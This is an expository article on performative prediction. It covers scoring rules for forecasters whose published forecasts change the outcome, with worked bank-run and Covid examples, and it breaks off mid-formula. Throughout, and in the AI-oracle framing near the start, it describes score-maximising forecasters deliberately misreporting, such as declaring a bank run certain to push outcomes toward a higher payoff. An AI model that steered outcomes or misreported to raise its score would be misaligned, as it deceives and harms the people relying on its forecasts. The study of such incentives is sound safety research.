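# Eliciting truthful probability forecasts over three or more outcomes from forecasters who influence the outcome

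## What is a truthful forecast when the forecast changes the outcome?

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster based on the reported probabilities and the actual outcome. Under a well-chosen rule, a forecaster who wants the highest expected payment can do no better than report what it believes. That guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but published forecasts often do. Economic forecasts move market prices, election forecasts change who turns out to vote, and a forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers onto it. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if publishing it can change the probabilities of the outcomes it is about.

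A forecaster with this kind of influence can sometimes get a higher score by misreporting. The *principal*, who chooses the scoring rule, wants accurate forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that if an event has two possible outcomes and the principal knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, the principal can choose a rule that makes the forecast's error as small as desired. They also proved that no such rule exists for three outcomes. Their interest came from AI safety, where some researchers have proposed "oracle" systems that only make forecasts and pursue no goals of their own, but the same mathematics applies to human forecasters.

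Their running example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before they decide whether to take their money out. Write p1 for the probability of a run that the newspaper prints. The probability that holds once readers have seen it is

f1(p) = p1 − 3(p1 − 1/10)(p1 − 3/5)(p1 − 9/10)/2.

Suppose the newspaper prints 30%. The three brackets are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, their product is 0.036, and three halves of that is 0.054. The chance of a run is therefore 24.6%, and the printed figure was too high from the moment anyone could read it. Other reports give other results:

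| Printed chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The correction is zero only for forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper can choose among three truthful forecasts for the same bank on the same day. A run has no single probability here until we specify which forecast the depositors will have read.

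### How scoring rules work

Take an event with n possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A report p is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. With two outcomes the possible reports form a line segment, because the second probability is whatever the first leaves over. With three they form a triangle: each corner stands for certainty in one outcome, and the centre gives each outcome a third. (Mathematicians call the general shape a simplex.)

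A scoring rule S assigns a payment S(p, i) to report p when outcome i occurs. The *quadratic rule* pays

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − ‖p‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. A forecaster who reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has ‖p‖² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and so receives 0.62 if the first outcome occurs, 0.22 if the second does and 0.02 if the third does. If those reported probabilities are also the true ones, the expected payment is 0.38. Now let the forecaster exaggerate and report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) while the true probabilities stay where they were. The payments become 0.86, −0.14 and −0.34, and their expected value falls to 0.32. Exaggeration has cost the forecaster 0.06.

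The *logarithmic rule* pays log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Under this rule, the forecaster loses about 0.09 (in natural logarithms) from the same exaggeration, and loses an infinite amount if an outcome they gave zero probability occurs. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers train large language models by minimising the loss −log pᵢ.

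S(p, q) is the expected payment when the report is p and the true distribution is q. A rule is *proper* if no misreport has a higher expected payment than the truth, so S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is *strictly proper* if every misreport has a lower expected payment. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the principal paid pᵢ, the forecaster in the example would expect 0.38 from reporting the truth and 0.5 from claiming certainty in the first outcome.

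One theorem describes all proper rules at once, and most of what mathematicians have proved about performative forecasts leans on it. In the form that the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave it in 2007, a rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G, with gradient g, such that

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p).

The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. Setting p = q shows that G(q) is the expected payment for a truthful report when the distribution is q. For the quadratic rule, G(q) = ‖q‖².

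The formula can be pictured as a bowl, the graph of G, above a table on which the triangle of three-outcome distributions lies flat. The quadratic bowl is 1 unit above the table at each corner and a third of a unit above it at the centre. Reporting p amounts to choosing the plane that touches the bowl directly above p. If outcome i occurs, the forecaster's payment is the height of that plane over corner i, so if the true distribution is q, the expected payment is the plane's height over q. A convex bowl never dips below any of its tangent planes, so none of them can be higher than the bowl over q. The plane that reaches the bowl's height over q is the one that touches it there, and the forecaster gets that plane by reporting q.

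The vertical gap between the bowl and the plane at q is the expected payment a forecaster loses by reporting p instead of q. This gap is called the *divergence*, D = G(q) − S(p, q). For the quadratic rule, it equals the squared distance between p and q, which in the example is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, as found above.

If the bowl has a straight stretch, several reports share a tangent plane and the forecaster has no reason to prefer the true one. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives this as the reason strict convexity and strict properness go together. Since the entries of q − p always sum to zero, adding the same constant to every entry of g(p) changes no payment, so we can take the entries of g(p) to sum to zero as well. For the quadratic rule with three outcomes, that gives g(p) = 2p − (2/3, 2/3, 2/3).

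*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the theorem, for finitely many outcomes, back to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971, and notes that smooth functions and their scoring rules correspond one-to-one. We can therefore search all smooth proper scoring rules by searching smooth convex (bowl-shaped) functions.

The argument from the picture compares heights over a single point q, so q must stay fixed while the forecaster picks a plane. McCarthy knew this and assumed that neither the forecaster nor the party paying for the forecast can influence the event (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*).

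### The response function

Oesterheld and colleagues drop McCarthy's assumption by replacing the fixed distribution q with a *response function* f. It maps each report p to f(p), the distribution the forecaster believes will hold once it has reported p. The forecaster may be unsure about other things that bear on the event, such as a rumour or a central bank's next move, but it averages over them, so f(p) depends only on p.

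We assume that the forecaster knows f and the principal does not. This is a strong assumption about the forecaster but a natural one about the principal. If she could write down f and solve for a truthful report herself, she would have little need for a forecaster.

What the principal may have is a rough idea of how much influence a forecast can exert. The *influence bound* L makes this precise:

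‖f(p) − f(p′)‖ ≤ L‖p − p′‖ for all reports p and p′.

Here ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. With L = 0, the forecast has no influence and the classical theory applies. With L = 0.5, shifting a reported probability in a two-outcome forecast by ten percentage points can shift the actual probability by at most five. In the bank example, the response is steepest at a report of about 53%, where each extra percentage point reported in the newspaper adds roughly 1.245 points to the chance of a run, so L must be at least 1.245.

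A *fixed point* is a report p with f(p) = p, so it is true once the forecaster has made it. We can measure how far any other report falls short by its *inaccuracy*, ‖p − f(p)‖, which is the distance between the report and the probabilities that hold after it is made, or by its distance from a fixed point p*. These two distances can differ a good deal. Suppose the only fixed point is 50%, and the real probability moves nine tenths as far from it as the report does. A report of 70% then produces a probability of 68%, so the report is off by only two points but is twenty points from the fixed point.

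For L below 1 the two measures constrain each other. By the triangle inequality, the distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. The last of these is at most L‖p − p*‖, because p* = f(p*). Rearranging gives

‖p − p*‖ ≤ ‖p − f(p)‖ / (1 − L).

The bound weakens as L approaches 1, and the 70% forecast, with L = 0.9, meets it exactly. Someone deciding whether to leave money in the bank cares about inaccuracy. The distance to the fixed point matters more for judging how far the forecaster has moved the world from where a truthful forecast would have left it.

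### When a truthful report exists

Economists debated this question well before anyone connected it to scoring rules. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because people would react to an authoritative forecast in ways that made it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani gave the first formal answer in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), using market prices, and Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. Both papers showed that a public prediction can still come true if the predicted quantity is bounded and depends continuously on the prediction.

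Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell Simon's argument for a single number between 0 and 1. It uses a square with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any unbroken curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge inside the square must meet this diagonal, and the prediction is correct wherever it does. The bank's curve starts above the diagonal, at 8.1%, ends below it, at 94.6%, and happens to cross it three times in between.

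With three or more outcomes the pencil argument no longer works, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is needed instead. It says that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region of n-dimensional space into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The triangle of distributions over three outcomes is such a region, so a continuous response has at least one truthful report. For example, suppose the response moves each reported probability to the next outcome, and the last to the first, so that a report of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) produces (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). This rotates the triangle by a third of a full turn. Only the centre, which gives each outcome a probability of one third, stays in place, so it is the only truthful report.

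Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists. *Economic Networks* (2022) lists this as the theorem's drawback, since there can be several fixed points and the theorem doesn't help tell them apart. If L is below 1, the fixed point is unique. If p and p′ were two different fixed points, the response would leave the distance between them unchanged, but the influence bound requires the response to shrink it. Banach's fixed-point theorem adds that applying f repeatedly from any starting report leads to the unique fixed point. The bank has three truthful forecasts, so its L must be at least 1. A fixed point can still be unique when L is not below 1, as in the rotation, which has L equal to 1 and only one fixed point.

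If the response jumps, there may be no truthful report. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large wave of infections exceeds one half, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing is certain to prevent the wave, which would otherwise be certain to occur. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the probability zero, and any other forecast makes it one, so no forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it.

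A forecast that makes itself wrong is *self-defeating*. Such forecasts are common even where truthful ones exist, and the 30% forecast for the bank is an example. In the Covid example, however, every forecast is self-defeating, because the probability of a wave jumps at a sharp threshold. Suppose instead that this probability falls steadily from one to zero as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%, perhaps because nobody can predict exactly what the officials will do with a borderline number. The probability no longer jumps, and a forecast of 50% is truthful. But L is now 50, so a small error in the forecast can shift the probability of a wave by 50 times as much. Any finite influence bound implies that f is continuous, so a principal who has good reason to assume one knows that a truthful forecast exists.

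The assumption that people respond smoothly to a forecast is a claim about people, as critics of the 1954 papers pointed out. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon's proof depends more on its assumptions about society than on its mathematics. This is a fair objection, since no theorem can establish that voters or depositors respond smoothly. It has less force against probability forecasts than against forecasts of a vote count, which must be a whole number. The probability that a candidate wins can vary smoothly with the published forecast, even though the candidate either wins or loses.

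Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's investigation in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response, including how far the public will believe the forecast, to find the correct public prediction. A truthful forecast might therefore exist without the forecaster ever finding it. The theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster knows f, so it covers only whether a forecaster who could report the truth would want to.

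One way around discontinuity is to accept a weaker standard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) lets the forecaster randomize its forecast and requires only *calibration*, meaning roughly that forecasts match outcomes on average across many cases. It shows that an algorithm can efficiently learn to make such forecasts however abruptly outcomes respond. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin each time and publish 49% or 51%. A wave would then follow half the time, so the forecasts would look calibrated to an observer who rounded them to 50%. Each single forecast would still be badly false, because a wave is certain after 49% and impossible after 51%. Calibration is therefore little help to a principal who acts on one forecast at a time.

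### Why fixed points, and what they leave out

Besides the fixed point, another possible standard of truthfulness is the probability that would have held had the forecaster kept silent, which Grunberg and Modigliani call the private prediction. Suppose that without the newspaper the chance of a run on the bank would have been 5%. If the newspaper prints 5%, the response function gives a chance of about 8.5%, so depositors who rely on the printed figure are using a number that was correct only without the newspaper. Oesterheld and colleagues defend the fixed point on these practical grounds. If there is no limit on a report's inaccuracy, the real probability of an event could be far above or below the reported one, and nobody could draw a useful conclusion from the report. If the inaccuracy is zero or small, people can act on the report as it stands. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the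 fixed points are also the performatively stable reports, meaning those that are best when the distribution they have produced is held fixed.

Oesterheld and colleagues also call fixed points "self-fulfilling", which can be misleading. In the comments on an earlier forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a reader objected that a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise comes true but isn't self-fulfilling, because the sun would have risen anyway. The reply conceded that ordinary usage probably requires at least two possible fixed points. The bank example meets that condition. If the newspaper prints 90% and a run follows, the forecast was accurate, but it also helped bring down the bank, which would have faced a 10% risk had the newspaper printed 10%.

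Truthfulness is therefore a limited virtue in a forecast, because it requires the report to match the world that results but doesn't restrict what that world is like. A truthful forecast can also be uninformative. At the 60% fixed point, the outcome is nearly as uncertain as a coin toss, with a variance of 0.24, compared with 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Perdomo constructs an extreme case, a response of outcomes to forecasts under which a predictor passes every bounded test of calibration and still has a squared error at least as large as that of any predictor in the comparison class.

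Scoring rules generally reward some fixed points more than others, so a forecaster has reason to prefer some truthful reports to others. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a powerful forecasting system would ideally not consider how to influence the world, or failing that, would choose good fixed points over bad ones. More modestly, they suggest asking a truthful system only questions that have a single, desirable fixed point. If the influence bound is below 1, the principal knows there is only one, but whether it is desirable depends on f, which she does not know.

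## Why do proper scoring rules stop rewarding truthful reports?

A proper scoring rule makes the truthful report the best one when the outcome distribution is fixed. When the forecast influences the outcome, each report p leads to its own distribution f(p), and the forecaster's expected payment is S(p, f(p)). The report then affects the payment both directly and through the distribution. A report that maximises this expected payment is *performatively optimal*.

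Putting f(p) in place of q in the divergence, D = G(q) − S(p, q), and rearranging gives

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − D(p, f(p)).

G(f(p)) is the expected score of a truthful report if f(p) were the distribution, and D is the penalty for reporting something else. If the forecaster has no influence, f(p) is the same for every report, so G(f(p)) is constant and the forecaster can only improve its expected score by reducing the penalty, which it does by reporting truthfully. A forecaster with influence can also look for reports that raise G(f(p)). Properness guarantees that D is never negative, and strict properness that D is zero only for a truthful report, but G can still be higher for some distributions than for others.

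Under the quadratic rule, G(q) is the sum of the squared probabilities, which grows as q approaches certainty in one outcome. The rule therefore rewards the forecaster for making the outcome more predictable. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026) show in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* that, with two outcomes, the expected Brier score (a rescaled version of the quadratic rule) is minus the squared error of the forecast, minus the variance of the outcome. A forecaster can gain from an inaccurate forecast if it reduces the variance by more than its squared error.

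### A forecast of 90% for an 80% event

Suppose that an event would have an 80% chance of happening if nobody forecast it, and that a published forecast pulls this chance a fifth of the way towards itself. If x is the reported probability, the resulting probability is

f(x) = 0.8 + 0.2(x − 0.8).

The influence bound L is 0.2, so there is exactly one truthful report, 80%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction (2022)* uses a response of this form and shows that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulation. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's options look like this:

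| Reported chance | Resulting chance | G(f(x)) | Penalty D | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 0.6568 | 0.0128 | 0.6440 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.6800 | 0 | 0.6800 |
| 85% | 81% | 0.6922 | 0.0032 | 0.6890 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.7048 | 0.0128 | 0.6920 |
| 95% | 83% | 0.7178 | 0.0288 | 0.6890 |
| 100% | 84% | 0.7312 | 0.0512 | 0.6800 |

The forecaster's expected score is highest for a report of 90%, which is eight percentage points above the probability that results from it. Even a report of 100% has the same expected score as a truthful report.

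The first small step away from the truth raises the expected payment more than any later step of the same size. If the forecaster reports 81% instead of 80%, G rises by about 0.0024 and the penalty is only about 0.0001. In general, reporting 0.8 + ε changes the expected payment by 0.24ε − 1.2ε². The gain from influence is proportional to the exaggeration and the penalty to its square, so the gain is larger when the exaggeration is small enough.

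The gain comes from the difference between the payments in each outcome. A forecaster who reports 80% receives 0.92 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. This is in effect a bet on the event with a stake of 1.2, so each percentage point added to the event's real chance raises the forecaster's expected payment by 0.012. Forecasters paid by proper scoring rules nearly always have such a stake, but it is harmless if they can't influence the outcome.

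The principal could try to cancel the stake by deducting 1.2 from the payment whenever the event happens. The deduction depends only on the outcome, so the rule remains strictly proper and D doesn't change. With this rule, a report of 0.8 + ε changes the expected payment by −1.2ε², so the truthful report is best. But she can choose 1.2 only if she already knows that the truthful report is 80%. If the truthful report were 60%, the same deduction would leave the forecaster with a stake of 0.8 against the event.

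A scoring rule that penalizes inaccuracy cannot remove the forecaster's stake in the outcome for every report. With two outcomes, the stake is the slope of G, and the rule penalizes inaccuracy only because this slope differs between reports. If the slope were zero everywhere, G would be flat, and all reports that give both outcomes some chance would earn the same payment, whether true or false. The principal would like the expected payment to be −D, the penalty for inaccuracy alone. But the expected payment under any scoring rule is linear in the true probabilities, and −D is not linear in them if the rule is strictly proper.

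Boeken and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Let P₀ and P₁ be two distributions and F a report. They prove that a classical scoring rule can't be proper for forecasts with unrestricted influence if

S(P₀, P₀) < S(F, P₁) < S(P₁, P₁).

A false report about an easily predicted outcome pays more than a true report about a less predictable one. In the example, P₀ is 80%, P₁ is 82% and F is 90%. The expected payment is 0.68 for reporting P₀ when P₀ is the true probability, 0.692 for reporting F when P₁ is the true probability, and 0.7048 for reporting P₁ when P₁ is the true probability.

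### The condition for a best report

The size of the misreport follows from calculus. Oesterheld and colleagues start from the formula S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)·(f(p) − p) and differentiate it with respect to the report. Write Dg and Df for the matrices of derivatives of g and f (this D stands for "derivative", and has nothing to do with the divergence). The gradient is

g(p) + Dg(p)(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p) − g(p).

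The two copies of g(p) cancel. If the best report is an *interior* one, meaning that it gives every outcome a probability above zero, the rest must equal zero, so

Dg(p)(p − f(p)) = Df(p)ᵀg(p).

The left side is the marginal cost of inaccuracy, the rate at which the expected payment falls as the report moves further from f(p), with f(p) held fixed. The right side is the marginal gain from influence, which combines how far the outcome distribution moves with how much the forecaster stands to gain from that move. At an interior optimum the two sides are equal.

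In the picture of the bowl and its tangent planes, choosing a different plane now also moves the point on the table above which the payment is measured. The forecaster gains if that point moves in the direction the plane slopes upward.

With two outcomes we can describe everything by the single probability x, and the condition becomes

g′(x)(x − f(x)) = f′(x)g(x).

For the quadratic rule, g(x) = 4x − 2 and g′(x) = 4. At a report of 90%, the loss side is 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 and the gain side is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, so the condition holds. At the truthful report of 80%, the loss side is zero but the gain side is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the forecast had no influence, f′ would be zero and the condition would reduce to the classical result, x = f(x).

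An optimum on the boundary need not satisfy the condition. Suppose the forecast pulls the event's chance halfway towards itself instead of a fifth of the way. The only truthful report is still 80%, which pays 0.68, but the forecaster now does best by reporting 100%. The real chance is then 90%, and the expected payment is 0.8. At that report, the marginal gain from influence (1.0) is well above the marginal cost of inaccuracy (0.4), and the forecaster stops only because it can't report more than 100%.

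### Every strictly proper rule fails for some response

These examples use the quadratic rule, which leaves open whether another rule would do better. Machine-learning researchers had already shown that performatively optimal and performatively stable predictions can differ under a given loss function. With scoring rules, the principal can choose the loss function, so Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a good choice could make the two predictions coincide.

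Their Proposition 1 shows that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that a truthful report scores best. For any such rule and any interior distribution p*, there is a response function with an influence bound below 1 that has p* as its only fixed point but gives some other report a higher expected score.

The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p for all p. Every report is then truthful and earns G(p). A strictly convex function has no maximum in the interior of its domain, so there is another interior report p′ with G(p′) > G(p*), and the forecaster strictly prefers p′. Now weaken the forecast's influence slightly, by letting the response pull every report a small fraction α of the way towards p*:

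f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*.

The influence bound is now 1 − α, which is below 1, so p* is the only fixed point and p′ has become a false report. Its expected payment is

S(p′, f(p′)) = G(p′) − α g(p′)·(p′ − p*).

This expected score changes continuously with α and equals G(p′) when α is zero. So for a small enough α, it is still above G(p*), the expected score from a truthful report.

The quadratic rule can fail to reward truthfulness even when the only truthful report is 50%, which is the one report that leaves the forecaster with no stake in the outcome, since both outcomes give a score of 0.5. With α = 0.8 (an influence bound of 0.2), the truth is the best report. With α = 0.4 (an influence bound of 0.6), reporting 90% makes the chance 74% and gives an expected score of 0.564, which is higher than 0.5. At this fixed point, the truth changes from the best report to the worst as the influence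 bound passes one half.

Proposition 1 shows that a principal who has to choose a strictly proper rule without knowing the response can't choose one that makes truthful reporting optimal for every response. Only strictly proper rules make the truth the only best report when the forecast has no influence, so no scoring rule does this both in that case and whenever the forecast has some influence. The proposition doesn't show that truthfulness fails for every response. It also doesn't show that truthfulness fails at p* for every influence bound, since the proof needs a small α, and therefore possibly a bound close to 1.

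### How special are the responses that reward the truth?

Theorem 2 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, a proper scoring rule rewards truthful reports only for contrived response functions. They prove that if the response function is drawn at random, then with probability 1 no interior report is both truthful and performatively optimal.

The reason lies in the condition for a best report. If p is truthful, then p − f(p) is zero and the marginal cost of inaccuracy vanishes. For p to be optimal as well, the marginal gain from influence, Df(p)ᵀg(p), must also vanish. With two outcomes this requires one of two coincidences:

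- The forecaster has no stake, g(p) = 0. Because G is strictly convex, this happens for at most one report, at the bottom of the bowl. The response would need to have a fixed point exactly there.
- The response is momentarily flat, f′(p) = 0, exactly where it crosses the diagonal.

A curve drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of passing through a point chosen in advance. It also has probability zero of being flat where it crosses the diagonal, because one number, the report, would have to satisfy two separate equations.

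Adding outcomes doesn't give the truth more chances to be optimal, even though the response can then be flat in one direction and steep in others. With n outcomes, a report has n − 1 free coordinates and a direction of movement has n − 2, so there are 2n − 3 unknowns. Requiring the report to be truthful imposes n − 1 equations, and requiring the response to be flat in the chosen direction imposes another n − 1, for 2n − 2 in total. There is always one more equation than there are unknowns (four equations in three unknowns for three outcomes), so a random response almost never satisfies them all.

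The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is twice differentiable and the random response is twice continuously differentiable. It also assumes that the response's value and slope at each report have a joint probability density, and that a single upper bound holds for these densities across all reports. No exact combination of value and slope therefore has positive probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing smooth random curves, restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1.

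The theorem depends heavily on the density assumption. This assumption excludes cases where there is a positive chance that nobody reads the forecast, because f is then constant and its slope is exactly zero. It also excludes a public that responds only to large differences. If depositors treat all printed figures between 5% and 15% alike, the response is flat over that range, and a truthful report of 10% satisfies the condition for a best report. Whether real responses have flat stretches is an empirical question, and I don't think we should assume smoothness where people sort forecasts into "safe" and "risky". The theorem covers neither reports that give some outcome zero probability nor the size of the errors.

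Exact truthfulness already fails with only two outcomes. Adding a third changes how small the principal can make the error.

### Choosing among several truthful reports

A forecaster that always told the truth would still prefer some truthful reports to others if several were available. At a fixed point D is zero, so the expected payment is G(p). Since G is convex, the forecaster favours fixed points towards the edges.

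Proposition 4 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that if a fixed point p is a weighted average of other fixed points, at least one of the others has a strictly higher expected score under any strictly proper rule. The expected score at p is G(p), and G is strictly convex, so G(p) is below the weighted average of G over the other fixed points. At least one of them must score higher than p. With two outcomes, the fixed point with the highest expected score is therefore always the one that gives the first outcome its lowest or highest probability. With three, a fixed point inside the triangle formed by three others never has the highest expected score.

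For the bank in the first section, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all truthful. Because 60% lies between the other two, no strictly proper rule gives it the highest expected score. Under the quadratic rule, its expected score is 0.52, while 10% and 90% both score 0.82. A forecaster restricted to truthful reports would therefore be indifferent between making the bank likely to survive and making it likely to fail.

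Other rules break the tie. Suppose the newspaper adds a bonus of 1 to the quadratic payment if a run happens. The rule is still strictly proper, but 90% now pays 1.72 and 10% pays only 0.92. The 60% forecast pays 1.12, so if the 90% fixed point didn't exist, the forecaster would choose 60% over 10%, even though the outcome at 60% is much harder to predict. Scoring rules therefore reward distributions with a high G. These are the predictable ones if the rule is symmetric and there are two outcomes, but not in general.

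However, the forecaster doesn't have to report truthfully. Under the plain quadratic rule, the report with the highest expected payment is a 100% chance of a run on the bank. The real chance is then 94.6%, and the expected payment is 0.892, compared with 0.82 for the best truthful forecasts. The logarithmic rule has no upper limit on its penalty for false certainty, so its best report is lower, at about 97%, with a real chance of about 94%. Under either rule, a system that maximizes only its score announces that a run is certain or nearly certain, even though a truthful forecast of 10% was available.

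The newspaper could instead add its bonus of 1 when no run happens. To choose this bonus, it needs to know which outcome it prefers, but not how depositors respond. The best report falls from 100% to about 2.5%, and the real chance of a run falls from 94.6% to about 8.2%. However, the error in the printed figure rises slightly, from 5.4 points to about 5.7.

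## How inaccurate are reports under the common scoring rules?

In the examples so far, the forecaster's best report was wrong by between three and ten percentage points. Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues limits how large this error can get. Suppose p is a performatively optimal report, and f, G and g are differentiable there. Then

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L‖g(p)‖ / γ.

The length ‖g(p)‖ is the steepness of the tangent plane at p, and it measures the forecaster's stake in the outcome. The number γ, which must be positive, is the curvature of the bowl at p in the direction where it curves least. It measures how quickly the penalty for inaccuracy grows.

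The proof asks what the forecaster would gain by moving its report slightly towards f(p). Call the inaccuracy d, and let the forecaster move a small fraction t of the way. The line from p to f(p) stays inside the set of distributions, so the forecaster can always make this move, even from a report of 0% or 100%. By the gradient formula in the previous section, the move has two effects on the expected payment:

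- The report becomes more accurate for the distribution f(p), which raises the payment by at least tγd².
- The distribution itself shifts, by at most L times the distance moved, or tLd. This lowers the payment by at most tL‖g(p)‖d.

Since p is the best report, the move can't raise the payment overall, so the gain is at most the loss. This means γd² ≤ L‖g(p)‖d, and dividing by γd gives the theorem.

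With two outcomes, we can apply the same formula to a single probability. For the event with an 80% chance, L was 0.2 and the best report was 90%. The quadratic rule has a stake of 1.6 and a curvature of 4 at that report, so the error is at most 0.2 × 1.6 / 4 = 0.08. The actual error was exactly eight points. (Straight-line distance counts the error in both probabilities, so it is √2 times the error in either one.)

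The principal controls only the ratio ‖g(p)‖/γ, because L depends on how people respond to the forecast. Scaling up every payment doesn't help, because it raises the stake and the curvature by the same factor. A bonus for one outcome changes the stake but not the curvature, so it reduces the ratio for some reports and increases it for others.

Theorem 3 also has a cruder form, which divides the largest stake at any report by the smallest curvature at any report. No rule can make that ratio very small. With two outcomes, if the slope of G rises at a rate of at least γ from 0 to 1, the slope's absolute value must be at least γ/2 at one end, so the ratio is at least one half. The quadratic rule achieves this bound. Comparing stake and curvature at each report separately is less restrictive, and with two outcomes it lets the principal make the ratio as small as she likes.

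### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

For the quadratic rule, g(p) = 2(p − u), where u is the uniform report that gives every outcome the same probability. The curvature is 2 in every direction, so the bound becomes

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L‖p − u‖ ≤ L√((n − 1)/n).

The second inequality holds because no report is further from uniform than one that gives a single outcome probability 1. The limit is 0.707L for two outcomes, 0.816L for three and 0.894L for five. With two outcomes, this means each probability is off by at most L/2, or ten percentage points if L is 0.2.

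The logarithmic rule has a lower limit with two outcomes. At a reported probability x, its stake is log(x/(1 − x)) and its curvature is 1/(x(1 − x)), so the ratio is

x(1 − x)·|log(x/(1 − x))|.

Both the stake and the curvature grow without limit as x approaches certainty, but the curvature grows faster, so the ratio falls back to zero:

| Reported chance | Ratio, quadratic rule | Ratio, logarithmic rule |
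|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 80% | 0.300 | 0.222 |
| 90% | 0.400 | 0.198 |
| 95% | 0.450 | 0.140 |
| 99% | 0.490 | 0.045 |

The logarithmic ratio reaches its maximum of about 0.224 at a report of about 82.4%. Oesterheld and colleagues give the resulting limit as 0.316L in straight-line distance, less than half the quadratic limit. For the 80% event, the best report under the logarithmic rule is about 85.5%, and making that report changes the real chance to 81.1%. The error is 4.4 points, compared with eight under the quadratic rule.

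This advantage may not carry over to more outcomes. At a report of (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) under the logarithmic rule, the small third probability gives the forecaster a large stake in avoiding the third outcome, but the expected score of an honest report still curves only gently as probability shifts between the first two. The ratio of stake to curvature is about 1.58, and it grows without limit as the third probability shrinks toward zero. Theorem 3 therefore gives no general limit on the error under the logarithmic rule with three outcomes, though the actual errors may still be small.

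Even with two outcomes, the ranking of rules can depend on how the outcome responds to the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* compares three strictly proper rules (quadratic, logarithmic and spherical) in a model that also fines forecasters when an audit exposes a misreport. When confident forecasts pushed the event's chance back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain, the quadratic and spherical rules kept reports closer than the logarithmic rule did to the chance that would have held without a forecast. That is a different standard from the fixed point, but the result is a reason not to treat the logarithmic rule as the safe default.

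Straight-line distance also understates errors about rare events. Suppose a truthful report would give a machine a 1% chance of failing, and L is again 0.2. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster reports about 0.42% and the real chance is about 0.88%. The error is less than half a percentage point, but the machine is about twice as likely to fail as reported. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster reports that failure is impossible, while the real chance is 0.8%. Either report would badly mislead an engineer deciding whether to install a backup, and the quadratic rule's report would be more misleading.

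### How far the best report can be from the truthful one

If L is below 1, there is only one truthful report p*, and the first section showed that its distance from any report p is at most the inaccuracy of p divided by 1 − L. Applying this to Theorem 3 gives Theorem 4:

‖p − p*‖ ≤ L‖g(p)‖ / ((1 − L)γ).

For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, this limits the distance to 12.5 points at L = 0.2 and 50 points at L = 0.5. Once L reaches two thirds, the limit is 100 points, which no longer restricts the distance.

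Juan Perdomo and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result to Theorem 4 in machine learning, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports. They showed that performatively stable and performatively optimal models lie within a distance of each other that is proportional to the model's influence and inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss. A developer can shrink this distance by adding a penalty term to the loss (regularisation). A principal can't do the same with a scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the penalty would make the rule improper, and the forecaster would then misreport even with no influence on the outcome.

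Proposition 3 shows that the weakness of the bound near L = 1 is unavoidable. For any strictly proper rule with two outcomes, there are responses with L below 1 whose best report is almost as far from the only truthful report as two reports can be. The construction uses a response that nearly confirms whatever the forecaster says, up to a ceiling. For example, let

f(x) = 0.8 − 0.97(0.8 − x) for reports below 80%,

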